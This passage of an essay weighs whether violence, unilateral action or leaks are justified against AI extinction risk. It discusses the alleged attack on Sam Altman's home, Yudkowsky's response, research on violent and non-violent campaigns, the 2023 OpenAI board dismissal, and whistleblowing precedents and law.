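These are allegations. Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges and eight state charges, including two of attempted murder. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His lawyers say he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, and WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes them calling the case "a property crime, at best". Prosecutors say he planned the attack for weeks. The judge refused bail, finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public, but accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July his lawyer told reporters he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack, and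 that the court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

The passages quoted in the complaint contain no estimate of how Altman's death would have lowered the risk from AI. They are about proving sincerity, and a letter addressed to Altman says that if he survived he should take it as "a sign from the divine". An FBI agent chose these lines to justify an arrest, so the rest of the document might contain different arguments. But the public record documents the attacker's fear of extinction much better than any weighing of consequences.

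PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), reprinting an Associated Press report, says he posted about 34 messages there. None openly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous.

### The movement's answer

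Yudkowsky responded to the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026). He wants an international treaty to supervise the specialised chips used for advanced AI, and he accepts that it would need to be backed by force. As a last resort, he would have states destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons, even in a nuclear-armed country. He rejects force that nobody can foresee. People can learn what a law requires and avoid punishment by obeying it, but an executive cannot know which stranger might attack him.

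He also argues that unlawful violence would fail. If one chief executive changed his mind about AI or died, his company would replace him, and if one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people at risk, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He adds that desperation doesn't make violence effective, just as a parent desperate to cure a child's cancer would not succeed by killing puppies.

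One reader thought this comparison too easy, because the attacker presumably saw Altman as partly responsible for the danger, while puppies have nothing to do with cancer. Others were uncomfortable that the essay spent so long explaining that murder would not work. Asked on social media whether he would approve of terrorism that did work, Yudkowsky replied that he had not said so and linked to his 2008 essay on why the ends do not justify the means.

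He therefore has two arguments. The factual one can persuade people who think only in terms of results, but only while they believe the facts. The 2008 argument applies to people who are certain they have found the exception, who are also the most likely to act on that belief.

Yudkowsky accepts that if an AI researcher gave up her salary, somebody else would do her work, though he leaves open whether that excuses her. By the same reasoning, a leak that only delayed one lab would achieve very little, and to achieve more it would have to get governments to act.

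Another reader disputed the distinction between states and everyone else. In the English Civil War, Parliament fought a king who was breaking the established rules, so its force was arguably more lawful than his. This is a fair objection to equating law with whoever governs, but it doesn't support a lone attacker who answers to nobody.

Yudkowsky accuses some of his opponents of taunting people who fear extinction for not being violent, because these opponents expect violence to help their own side. There is some evidence of a related tactic. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston connected an account called "John Doomer" to Build American AI, a group allied with the industry's political fund. Two weeks before the attack, the account answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. No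 court has established the connection, and nothing suggests that Moreno-Gama saw the post.

The protest groups already had rules against violence. PauseAI tells protesters to stay peaceful and within the law. Stop AI deliberately breaks minor laws, for instance by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, but requires its members to be non-violent. In November 2025, Stop AI said that one of its founders had assaulted a colleague and renounced non-violence. The group expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

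Stop AI only had to notice that this man had given up the rule, whereas a group that weighed the consequences of each decision might have argued about whether his new views were mistaken. The warning also gave outsiders a reason to believe Stop AI's other promises, since the group risked embarrassment by going to the police.

### Whether violent campaigns succeed

Yudkowsky says, without naming a source, that non-violent movements reach their goals more often than violent ones. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to the number of participants, since many more people will join a peaceful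 campaign, including people with friends in the police or the army.

Critics think the data overstate the success rate of peaceful campaigns, because governments may crush many of them before they grow large enough for historians to record. Suppose that about 100 of the 323 campaigns were non-violent and 53 of those succeeded. If historians had missed another 100 peaceful failures, the success rate would fall to about 26% (53 ÷ 200), the same as for violent campaigns. It seems unlikely that historians missed that many peaceful failures and hardly any violent ones, but the example shows how much the gap depends on which campaigns are counted.

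Other critics object to the categories, because many campaigns in the non-violent group included riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that unarmed violence, such as throwing stones and petrol bombs, often accompanied moves towards democracy in authoritarian countries. Peaceful methods have also become less effective. Chenoweth (2020) reported that since 2010 fewer than 34% of non-violent campaigns had succeeded, although the success rate of violent ones had fallen to about 8%.

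None of these campaigns closely resembles an effort to regulate an industry in a democracy, but experiments on public opinion come closer. A 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues combined studies in which people read news reports of protests. Peaceful protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The evidence that peaceful protest helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that violence backfires. The studies also measured opinions immediately after reading, and a critic points out that they miss any effect of fear.

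### The board that dismissed Altman

A drastic step can also be legal, as when four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had been "not consistently candid" with them. They told Microsoft, the company's largest investor, minutes before the announcement and gave the staff no examples. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

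Helen Toner, one of the three, later said the directors kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. She said he had withheld information from the board for years. Altman's supporters disputed this account. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also said the directors had not removed him over concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products and had not expected to destabilise the company.

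If the law firm is right, the episode was a dispute about honesty, not the safety coup that many people still describe. A chief executive's honesty does matter more, though, at a company that believes its product could be catastrophic.

OpenAI's directors voted on removing Altman, and voting is one remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but they voted only among themselves. Hundreds of employees could undo the decision, and many of them had strong reasons to want Altman back because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. A director counting indirect effects should have asked what the staff would do on the first evening. Publishing specific evidence with the announcement would have kept the advantage of surprise and given employees something to weigh against their shares. The removal might still have failed, since Altman was popular.

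Three of the four directors lost their seats and their say over what the company did next. All four had obeyed the law but ignored an ordinary expectation that people with power explain themselves to those whose lives they are about to upset.

### Leavers, letters and leaks

Some employees found a way to speak without breaking their word. Kokotajlo, for example, refused to promise never to criticise OpenAI. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that departing employees who would not sign such a promise could lose shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred signers from disclosing their existence, so whoever showed Piper the documents had probably breached one. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause on forfeiting shares.

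Few people now criticise that disclosure. The documents contained no technical secrets that rivals could use, readers could judge the clauses for themselves, and the promise served mainly to hide the company's conduct. The researcher's plans differ on the first two points, because rivals could use them and only specialists could tell whether they were dangerous.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies not to enforce bans on criticism and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body. It also asked them not to punish employees who publish confidential information after other channels have failed. This is Sidgwick's kind of exception because the signatories stated the conditions openly and wanted them to apply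 to everyone. The letter does not specify who decides whether the other channels have failed, and a frustrated employee will probably reach that conclusion sooner than her employer would.

Jacob Coxon drew attention to AI risk without disclosing secrets. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". According to Obsolete, his message got over 100 million views in a day.

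The tobacco scientist Jeffrey Wigand is a closer parallel to an AI lab employee than Ellsberg, the usual example of a justified breach outside AI. Wigand had been head of research at Brown & Williamson and had signed a confidentiality agreement. In 1995 and 1996 he testified and told a television programme that the company knew nicotine was addictive and had manipulated its effect, and few people today think he should have kept quiet. The company sued him but dropped the suit in 1997 during settlement talks with American states.

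The product Wigand described was already killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, so he did not need to estimate a small probability, and lawyers could check his claims against internal documents. People also remember him because he was right, as they remember other mavericks who succeeded. Crimes by people who talked about the greater good make more news than years of kept promises. The remembered cases therefore cannot show how often breaking rules for a greater good turns out well.

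These cases show even less about methods of deciding. None of these people left a calculation that others can check, and their recorded motives include money, fear, loyalty and anger. Bankman-Fried came closest to the textbook naive consequentialist, but he too may have been improvising.

Whistleblowers now have more legal options than Wigand had. Since January 2026, a California law has protected employees of large AI developers who assess safety risks, if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general. It also requires the developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. If the researcher works in California and the law covers her job, she may be able to hand over her evidence without giving the plans to the press or to rivals, and her agreement could not lawfully stop her. She would have to show reasonable grounds to believe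 the danger is real, which is easier to judge than whether a leak would cut the risk by 1 in 100,000. The attorney general's office would then need someone who understands the plans to evaluate her report.
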